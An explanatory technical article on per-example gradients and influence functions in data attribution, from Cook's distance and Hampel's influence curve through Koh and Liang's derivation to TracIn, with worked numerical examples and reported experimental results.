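# What one example does to a language model's parameters: per-example gradients and influence functions

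## What a per-example gradient is

A per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of a model's loss on one example with respect to every parameter. Moving the parameters a small distance against this vector lowers the loss on that example faster than moving them the same distance in any other direction. Language model researchers use per-example gradients mainly for training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of the trained model. They also use them to work out what a single training update changes and to study how a model groups tasks and concepts. In the 1970s, statisticians developed ways to estimate how a fitted model would change without one of its data points. Machine learning researchers later adopted one such estimate, the influence function, which is calculated from gradients and curvature.

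### Loss and the gradient step

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model, and most of them are entries of matrices. By the last layer the network has turned the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden state. An output matrix $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies $h$ and gives token $k$ a score $z_k$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

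$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the actual next token is number $t$, the usual loss is $L = -\log p_t$. It is zero when the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The loss on a longer text is the sum or the average over its tokens. When the example is a prompt with an answer, the average often covers only the answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) defines the per-example gradient using this answer-only average, so that it matches the update the example would contribute during fine-tuning.

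Write $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $g = \nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient. A gradient step of size $\eta$ (the learning rate) is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

Training consists of many such steps. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text, and every token serves as a target. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. Along the way, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. An example's gradient depends on the parameters at which it is computed, so the same sentence has a different gradient at an early checkpoint than at a late one. Kim and colleagues, for instance, computed gradients at ten pretraining checkpoints of the open model OLMo, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens into training, and again after the later stages of fine-tuning.

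### The gradient of a single layer

The gradient has a simple form inside each linear layer, meaning a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. Suppose one nudges the single weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Only the output $y_i$ changes, and it changes by $\varepsilon x_j$. If $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $y_i$, then the derivative with respect to the weight must be $\delta_i x_j$. Collecting all the weights gives

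$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top$$

This is an outer product, which multiplies a column vector by a row vector to give a matrix of the products of their entries. Here $x$ is the layer's input on the forward pass, and $\delta$ is the error signal that arrives from the layers above on the backward pass.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the error signal at the output matrix as $p_k - 1$ for the correct token and $p_k$ for every other token. This is the predicted distribution minus the distribution that puts all the probability on the correct token. A model that already gives the correct token a probability near 1 has almost no error there, and so almost no gradient. For earlier layers, backpropagation multiplies the error by the transposed weight matrix of the layer above and by the slope of any nonlinear function in between, repeating this at each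 layer down through the network.

A case with three possible tokens shows all of this in numbers. Let the output matrix be all zeros, so that every logit is zero and each token has probability 1/3. Let the hidden state be $h = (1, 2)$ and let token 1 be correct. The error is then $(-2/3,\ 1/3,\ 1/3)$, and the gradient on the output matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2/3 \\ 1/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2/3 & -4/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

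A step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of this matrix from $W$. For the same hidden state the logits become 0.333, −0.167 and −0.167, and the probability of token 1 rises from 0.333 to about 0.452. (The earlier layers do not move at all in this first step, because the error they receive has passed through a matrix of zeros.)

The update can also change predictions in contexts that the model did not train on. In another context with hidden state $(1, 1)$, the probability of token 1 rises to about 0.403. In a third, with hidden state $(2, -1)$, the probabilities stay the same, because $(2, -1)$ is orthogonal to $h$ ($1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot (-1) = 0$) and the step added a multiple of $h$ to each row of $W$.

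Real examples have many tokens, and each position has its own input $x_i$ and error $\delta_i$ at the layer. The gradient for the sequence is the sum of their outer products, $\sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top$ (divided by the number of target tokens if the loss is an average). Because later tokens attend to earlier ones, the error at one position also includes contributions from the predictions that follow it. Katz and colleagues prove that a sequence of $n$ tokens gives a gradient matrix of rank at most $n$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ten pairs of vectors determine all of the nearly 17 million entries in the gradient of a ten-token sentence.

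### What a step on one example does to another

Call the training example A and some other example B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. For any small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters, calculus gives the change in the loss on B as approximately $g_B \cdot \Delta\theta$. A step on A makes the change $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_A$. Putting the two together,

$$L_B(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

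Training on example A also lowers the loss on example B if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Nearly every gradient-based attribution method starts from this first-order rule.

For a single token and a single layer the dot product splits into two factors, $(\delta_A \cdot \delta_B)(x_A \cdot x_B)$. One compares the errors and the other compares the inputs. In the three-token case the rule can therefore be checked by hand:

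| Hidden state of B | Correct token for B | Dot product with A | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), which is A itself | 1 | 3.33 | −0.333 | −0.304 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −0.200 | −0.190 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | +0.100 | +0.110 |
| (2, −1) | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule overestimates the fall in A's loss by about 10%. It treats the loss as a straight line, but the true loss curves, falling less steeply as the model's prediction improves. The next term in the expansion uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Here that term is 0.028, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. The term grows with the square of the step size, so the rule is more accurate for smaller steps. With a step of 0.01, it predicts a fall of 0.0333, and the actual fall is 0.0331.

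Whether the steps in real training are small enough has to be tested by experiment. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared predicted and actual loss changes for a network of 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The correlation was 0.978 across individual update steps and 100 test images. This is good evidence for the rule in a small network with plain gradient steps, but it covers only one step at a time, and errors can add up over a whole training run.

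Training also departs from the simple step by averaging the gradient over a batch of $b$ examples, so each example's gradient is weighted by $1/b$. This affects the rule little, because the rule is linear and divides the predicted change in loss among the examples in the batch. Garima and colleagues point out that there is no such obvious way to divide the actual change in loss.

The optimizer causes more trouble, because most language models train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and rescales the update separately for each parameter, so the parameters no longer move along $-g_A$. The general form $g_B \cdot \Delta\theta$ still holds for small steps, but $\Delta\theta$ has to be the step Adam actually takes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, report that scores which assume plain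 gradient steps had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions of examples under Adam. The paper also gives 0.74 for the agreement of such scores with measured changes in performance, so the size of the error seems to depend a good deal on what is compared. Their own scores, which account for Adam, reached more than 0.99.

Many researchers replace the dot product with the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients and always lies between −1 and 1. In the table, A and the example with hidden state (1, 1) and correct token 1 have a cosine of 0.95. If that hidden state were (10, 10), the dot product at the same starting point would be ten times as large, but the cosine would stay the same. Kim and colleagues explain that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses the cosine so that an answer's length, which affects the size of its gradient,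 doesn't dominate the score. Unlike the dot product, the cosine doesn't predict how much the loss will change. Both are measures of gradient similarity, whereas influence functions also correct for curvature.

### The neural tangent kernel

Theorists know this dot product, apart from the error factors, as the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that scores how alike two inputs are. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, built theirs from the gradients of the network's outputs, with no loss involved. If $J_A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits on A with respect to all the parameters, the kernel for A and B is $K = J_B J_A^\top$, and the chain rule gives

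$$g_A \cdot g_B = \delta_B^\top\, K\, \delta_A$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the errors at the logits. In the three-token case $K$ is just the number $h_A \cdot h_B$ times the identity matrix. Dot products of the loss gradients themselves also form a kernel, and *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses the name "loss path kernel" for their accumulated value along a training run.

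Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, which makes training much easier to analyse. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tracked it in a digit classifier and found that its magnitude varied considerably during training, while the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. Ren also took a single, deliberately large training step on an image of a 4. The step raised the probability of the label "4" both for that image and for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but left the predictions for an image of a 0 almost unchanged.

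There is some disagreement over whether a measure of similarity should include the errors. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, measured how similar two inputs are to a network by how much changing the output for one would change the output for the other. They deliberately left out the loss. They argue that when some training labels are wrong, the errors that remain at the end of training point in random directions and add noise to any similarity measure that includes them. In the two middle rows of the table, the hidden state is the same, but the dot product changes sign with the correct token. That sign is useful for attribution, because an example that teaches the wrong continuation should count against the right one, but it is a nuisance when measuring how similar two inputs are to the network.

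### Computing per-example gradients

Ordinary training doesn't need separate gradients, because the optimizer uses only their average over the batch. Software computes that average directly, with one large matrix multiplication per layer. Storing the separate gradients would also take a lot of memory, since each has as many entries as the model has trained parameters. If a model has 7 billion trained parameters, one gradient at two bytes per number takes 14 gigabytes, and the gradients of a million examples would take 14 petabytes.

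LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights, makes the gradients smaller, but they are still large. In the experiments of *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the trained matrices had 129.9 million entries, or about 260 megabytes per gradient. The methods there that use full gradients hold only the gradients of the queries (the outputs whose causes in the training data one wants to find) and stream the training documents past them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) reduces the size by computing per-example gradients for only the last layer. Many methods instead compress the gradients, usually with a random projection.

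The obvious way to get separate gradients is to run the model on one example at a time. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, explained why this is slow: graphics processors are efficient because they handle a whole batch in parallel, and batches of one waste that capacity. He also gave a shortcut for cases where one needs only the length of each gradient. The squared length of an outer product is the squared length of one vector times that of the other,

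$$\|\delta\, x^\top\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2\, \|x\|^2$$

and the backward pass for the batch has already produced both vectors for every example. In the three-token case this gives $2/3 \times 5 = 10/3$, the value in the first row of the table. For $m$ examples and $n$ layers of width $p$, the extra work grows as $mnp$, against $mnp^2$ for the obvious method.

Goodfellow's formula assumes one input vector per example in each layer. A text has one for every token, and the outer products of different tokens overlap. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, use the general version, which gives the exact dot product of two sequence gradients in a layer:

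$$g_A \cdot g_B = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (x_i^A \cdot x_j^B)\,(\delta_i^A \cdot \delta_j^B)$$

The gradient matrices never have to be stored in memory, but every token in A has to be compared with every token in B, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the input and error vectors take less space than the full matrix if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens. For long texts and large numbers of comparisons, building the matrices can take less work, so the library estimates the work each method would take for each layer and uses the one that takes less.

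With such methods, collecting per-example information during training now takes fairly little extra time. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that its first-order method computed gradient dot products while training GPT-2 small in close to the normal running time. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, records compressed per-example gradients and the statistics needed for a curvature correction during training, which avoids the separate pass over the training data that most attribution tools make. The recording added 2.6% to the time of LoRA fine-tuning for a model of 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one of 6.9 billion. The two runs used different number formats, so these figures do not show how the added time grows with model size.

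### Step, removal and prompt

The question of what an example "does" to a language model can mean different things. The first-order rule predicts how one training step on A, starting from the current parameters, will change the loss on B. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the study of such effects and how they accumulate "learning dynamics".

A separate question is how the finished model would differ if A had never been in the training set. The direct test is to retrain without A and measure the difference, called the leave-one-out effect. Influence functions try to estimate this effect without retraining. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) makes a similar distinction between methods that vary the training set and methods that hold it fixed and follow the parameters through training. The two questions can have completely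 different answers. Suppose the training data contain the same paragraph twenty times. Each copy may have moved the parameters when the model was trained on it, yet Garima and colleagues observe that deleting one copy will probably change nothing, because the remaining copies have the same effect. An attribution score near zero would be correct for the removal of one copy but badly misleading about the influence of the paragraph as a whole.

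An example can also affect a model's output at inference, without changing any parameters. A user who puts a worked problem into the prompt often gets a better answer to the next problem. If the output layer computes the logits as $Wh$, a training step changes $W$ and the weights that produce $h$, while adding the worked problem to the prompt changes only $h$.

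## Removing one data point in statistics and neural networks, 1974 to 2017

A regression predicts an outcome from several measured variables. To check whether the result depends on one unusual observation, an analyst can delete that observation and fit the regression again. For linear regression, a formula gives the same answer using only the original fit.

### Influential observations in regression

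Let observation $i$ have explanatory variables $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\hat\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where the residual $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top \hat\beta$ is the part of the outcome that the fit misses. A large residual is an obvious warning sign but not a reliable one. An observation with very unusual explanatory variables can pull the fit towards itself and so end up with a small residual. Its leverage measures this pull:

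$$v_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

The matrix $X$ has one row of explanatory variables per observation. If $y_i$ rose by 1, the fitted value for observation $i$ would rise by $v_i$, which lies between 0 and 1.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined residual and leverage into the measure that statisticians now call Cook's distance. Deleting observation $i$ changes the coefficients by exactly

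$$\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, r_i}{1 - v_i}$$

and Cook's distance is the size of this change relative to the uncertainty of the coefficients:

$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)^\top X^\top X\, (\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)}{p\, s^2} = \frac{t_i^2}{p} \cdot \frac{v_i}{1 - v_i}$$

In this formula $p$ is the number of coefficients, $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the noise, and $t_i$ is the studentized residual, which is the residual divided by its standard error. An observation with a studentized residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 has about the same distance as one with a studentized residual of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25. Someone who looked only at residuals would notice the second observation but miss the first.

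Cook tried the measure on a well-known data set that relates employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 the highest leverage, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the largest distance. Deleting 1951 would move the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region. Cook wrote that in an uncomplicated analysis one would like the coefficients to stay well within a region of about 10% when any single observation is deleted. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) later covered the subject at book length.

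The influence function itself comes from robust statistics, which studies how badly a few wrong data points can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function $T$ of the whole distribution $F$ of the data and took its first derivative. In modern notation, one replaces a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with copies of a single value $x$ and measures how fast the estimate moves:

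$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution that puts all its probability on $x$. For the mean, this derivative is $x$ minus the mean, so it grows without limit as $x$ moves away. For the median it stays bounded. With the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, changing the 10 to 1,000 moves the mean from 4 to 251.5 and leaves the median at 2.5. Hampel's purpose was to compare estimators rather than data points.

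### Deriving the influence function

A neural network has no exact deletion formula like Cook's, but Hampel's derivative carries over to models that minimize an average loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation. Let

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

be the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the parameters $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimize $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

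$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

This equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ must also be zero:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon)\right] \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

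Write $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian of the average loss and $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ and solving gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1} g_z$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. If the parameters moved in a straight line as the weight changed, the removal would shift them by

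$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_z$$

and, by the chain rule, the loss on a query $q$ would change by

$$L(q, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

A positive value means that the loss on the query would rise without $z$, so $z$ was helping. Papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of $z$, which is $-g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$, so helpful examples get negative values. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language classifiers, reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

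Apart from the inverse Hessian, the formula is the dot product of two per-example gradients. The inverse Hessian divides each direction in parameter space by its curvature, because an example can shift the minimum a long way along a flat direction but only slightly along a steep one. This division can change the sign of the result. For example, if two parameters have curvatures 10 and 0.1, and the gradients are $g_z = (2, 1)$ and $g_q = (1, -1)$, the dot product is $2 - 1 = 1$, so a training step on $z$ would lower the loss on $q$. The influence formula gives $2/10 - 1/0.1 = -9.8$, so the trained model would have a lower loss on $q$ if $z$ had less weight.

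The derivation rests on several assumptions. The gradient of $R$ must be zero at $\hat\theta$, so training must have reached a true minimum. The loss must have second derivatives, and the Hessian must be invertible, which rules out a loss that is perfectly flat in even one direction. Koh and Liang assume that $R$ is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and that its Hessian is positive definite. The Hessian is then invertible, and there is only one minimum that a retrained model could reach. The change must also be small, because the formula extends the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Large neural networks usually break some of these conditions, because developers stop training them before they reach a minimum, and their loss has many minima and many nearly flat directions.

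### An example with four numbers

Estimating a mean satisfies every assumption except that the change be small. Let the data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on a data point $x$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The estimate that minimizes the average loss is the mean, $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient for the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the influence function predicts that removing the 10 shifts the estimate by

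$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$$

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

The example is simple enough to follow the estimate exactly as the weight of the 10 changes:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = 4 + \frac{6\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

The influence function keeps the $6\varepsilon$ and drops the denominator, which is the curvature of the reweighted loss. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature, so the other three points constrain the estimate less and it moves further. The actual change is −1.5 divided by 0.75, or −2, rather than −1.5.

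This is the same correction as in Cook's deletion formula. A mean is a regression with a constant and no other variables, in which each of the four points has leverage 1/4. For least squares in general, the influence function's estimate equals the exact change in the coefficients times $1 - v_i$. With a thousand points, the estimate would understate the shift in the mean by only 0.1%. But in a regression, a single observation can have high leverage even in a large data set, and the approximation is worst for those observations.

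Predicting the change in a query's loss adds another error, because the formula treats that loss as a straight line, as the first-order rule for a training step does. Suppose the query is the value 2, on which the loss at $\hat\theta = 4$ is 2 and the gradient is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change this loss by $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 \times (-6) = -3$, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. The loss actually falls by 2, to zero. The formula predicts too large a drop because the straight-line error outweighs the underestimate of the shift here. The sign is still correct, because the 10 was making the estimate worse for the query.

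### Avoiding the full Hessian

Most of the earlier work in statistics used small data sets. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters, and at that size inverting a matrix is trivial. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang therefore never write it down. They need only its product with a vector $v$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$:

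$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\, \nabla R(\hat\theta + r v)\bigg|_{r=0}$$

A technique that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this product exactly in roughly the time it takes to compute a gradient. The remaining task is to find $s = H^{-1} g_q$. This vector depends on the query but not on the training example, so it only has to be computed once per query. Each training example's score is then the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient.

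One way to find $s$ is to minimize $\tfrac{1}{2} s^\top H s - g_q^\top s$ with the method of conjugate gradients, since the minimum lies where $Hs = g_q$. Each step needs one product $Hv$, which takes a full pass through the training data because $H$ is an average over all of it.

For larger data sets Koh and Liang use a stochastic estimate that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan had developed for optimization. It relies on a series for the inverse,

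$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$$

and builds up the answer by repeating

$$s_j = g_q + (I - H_j)\, s_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian on one randomly chosen training example or a small batch. The series converges only if the curvature is positive and not too large, so the loss may have to be scaled down first. If $H$ is the single number 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the correct inverse, 2. Flat directions take much longer. For a curvature of 0.01, the total after 100 terms is still about 37% short of the correct value of 100.

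At a point that isn't a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in which the loss curves downwards. Koh and Liang then use damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for a small positive $\lambda$. This amounts to penalizing movement away from the current parameters. Damping makes the inverse stable but changes the scores, most of all along flat directions. In the example with curvatures 10 and 0.1, a damping of 0.01 changes the score from −9.8 to −8.9, and a damping of 1 changes it to −0.73. If the damping is above 9.8, the score is positive, like the plain dot product. With very strong damping, the influence function is gradient similarity on a smaller scale. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, point out that choosing $\lambda$ is hard when nobody knows the correct scores.

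Damping doesn't make the gradient zero, so Koh and Liang give a separate argument for networks that have not finished training. Imagine upweighting $z$ and then taking one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. To first order, the parameters move by

$$-H^{-1} g - \varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the average loss that training has left over. The term $-H^{-1}g$ is the same whichever example one upweights. Differences between training examples therefore come from the influence term, and a ranking of examples can still make sense near a minimum. The argument covers only a single step, though, and says little about where further training would lead.

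### How well the predictions matched retraining

Koh and Liang tested the estimates against actual leave-one-out effects on a test example's loss. A logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, satisfied the assumptions. For the most influential images, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The stochastic estimate was also accurate.

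To test the approximation where the theory's assumptions did not hold, they trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, on a tenth of the same data. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite. With a damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This was the only full neural network in the comparison, and it had just 2,616 parameters because repeated retraining took so much computation. They measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing network without the example, which keeps the new parameters near the old ones, where the approximation is most likely to be accurate. A network trained from scratch could end up with very different parameters.

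The third model was a linear support vector machine that told 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - s)$, where $s$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. The loss consists of two straight pieces that meet in a corner, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian therefore contains no information about how soon an example's loss will go flat, and the predicted changes were much too large. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but calculated influence with a smooth version of the loss,

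$$t \log\!\left(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\right)$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. The correlation with retraining on the original loss was 0.95 for $t = 0.001$ and 0.91 for $t = 0.1$. Some modern networks also have corners in their loss, because they use piecewise linear functions between layers, so this result suggested that corners alone need not rule the method out.

### What the method was for

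Koh and Liang applied influence functions mostly to models simpler than the convolutional network. In one application, they compared two classifiers of dogs and fish. The first, a support vector machine, relied on training images that were close to the test image pixel by pixel. The second was Inception, a large image network, with only its top layer trained on the new task. For a test image of a clownfish, the training images that helped Inception most showed the fish's distinctive markings, and some images of dogs also helped it recognize the fish.

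Koh and Liang also used influence to debug a data set. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 cases, with 127 features each, to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting its coefficients did little to reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

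Wrong labels are a more common problem. Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and ranked the emails by their influence on their own loss. An email's influence on its own loss estimates how much worse the model would do on that email if it had not trained on it. Checking emails in this order corrected the labels faster than checking them at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

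An attacker can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence with respect to the pixels of a training image to find how to alter the image to increase the loss on a chosen test image. They made changes too small to see, retrained the top layer of Inception, and repeated the process. Each attack targeted a single test image and had its own altered training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

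These results encouraged the belief that one could explain a neural network's prediction by identifying the training examples responsible for it, without retraining the network to test each one. Koh and Liang hoped that this approach would become "a standard part of the toolkit" for developing and diagnosing models. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* applied it to text, as an alternative to heatmaps that highlight important input words. But most of the practical successes involved convex models, or a network with a single trainable layer, which is mathematically a logistic regression. Koh and Liang also left open how to handle larger changes, such as removing all the patients from one hospital. Deng and colleagues call Koh and Liang's paper seminal but note that its experiments covered only small networks, and later studies found that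 its assumptions often fail in deep ones.

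## Following the training run, and the doubts of 2020 to 2022

An influence function uses only the finished model and assumes that training reached a minimum. In 2020 Garima and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither a minimum nor a Hessian, because it follows the training run. Over the next two years, other researchers compared influence functions with retraining in larger networks and often found poor agreement.

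### TracIn

Suppose that training uses one example per step. Whenever it uses the example $z$, the loss on a query $q$ changes a little. Garima and colleagues define the influence of $z$ as the total of these reductions:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[ L(q, \theta_t) - L(q, \theta_{t+1}) \big]$$

where $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$. If one adds up the scores of all training examples, every step counts exactly once, so the total is the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. (Influence function scores add up to zero at a minimum, because the gradients of the training examples cancel there.) Examples with positive scores are "proponents" of the query, and those with negative scores are "opponents".

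To compute this directly, one would have to know the query before training and measure its loss at every step. TracIn therefore applies the first-order rule and replaces each reduction with $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_z$, divided by the batch size if training uses batches. That still takes the parameters at every step, which nobody stores. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$. It assumes that training visits each example once between one checkpoint and the next, at a constant learning rate $\eta_i$. The parameters at the moment of the visit are unknown, so the method substitutes those of the next checkpoint:

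$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_i)$$

The four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 can serve as an example again, with the gradient $\theta - x$ on a data point $x$. Let the learning rate be 0.01 and the query be the value 2, and suppose that there is an early checkpoint at $\theta = 0$ and a late one at $\theta = 4$. The 10 then gets these scores:

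| Checkpoint | Gradient on the 10 | Gradient on the query | Learning rate × product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | −10 | −2 | +0.20 |
| $\theta = 4$ | −6 | 2 | −0.12 |

The sum is 0.08, which makes the 10 a weak proponent. Early in training the estimate was too low for the query, and the 10 helped by raising it. By the end the 10 was raising it too far. The influence function gave the 10 a negative score because it uses only the last checkpoint.

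TracIn needs no damping or matrix inversion. It can also score an example that was never in the training data, by estimating how much that example would have helped if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when gradients are tiny. In their digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the final checkpoint did.

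Their main test was finding wrong labels. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing a tenth of the labels to the most plausible wrong class. They ranked each training example by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, against less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer here, but TracIn also did better on handwritten digits, where both used all the parameters. An example's TracIn score for itself is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so a good result on this test shows that mislabelled examples have large gradients, but gives little evidence about whether the scores for other queries are correct.

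TracIn also worked on text. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia entries into 14 classes. They removed misclassified training examples, which have such large gradients that they appear as proponents or opponents of many queries. They then looked for opponents of the entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. The top three were entries about artists with political connections, including a Polish Renaissance poet who was also a politician.

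### How later training changes the effect of an early step

TracIn adds up the effects of separate steps as if each effect lasted unchanged to the end of training. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) that the order of the steps does not affect this sum. In a real run, a change to one step alters all the steps after it.

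To see how, suppose that training skips $z$ at step $s$. The parameters then differ from those of the original run by $\eta_s g_z$. At the next step the gradient differs too, by approximately the Hessian times this displacement. Each later step $k$ therefore multiplies the displacement by $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. At the end of training, after $T$ steps, the query's loss has changed by approximately

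$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

In the example with four numbers, the curvature is always 1, so each later step shrinks the displacement by 1%. After 500 steps, less than 0.7% of it remains. The early step on the 10 added 0.20 to its TracIn score but has almost no effect on the final estimate. But the displacement would persist along a flat direction.

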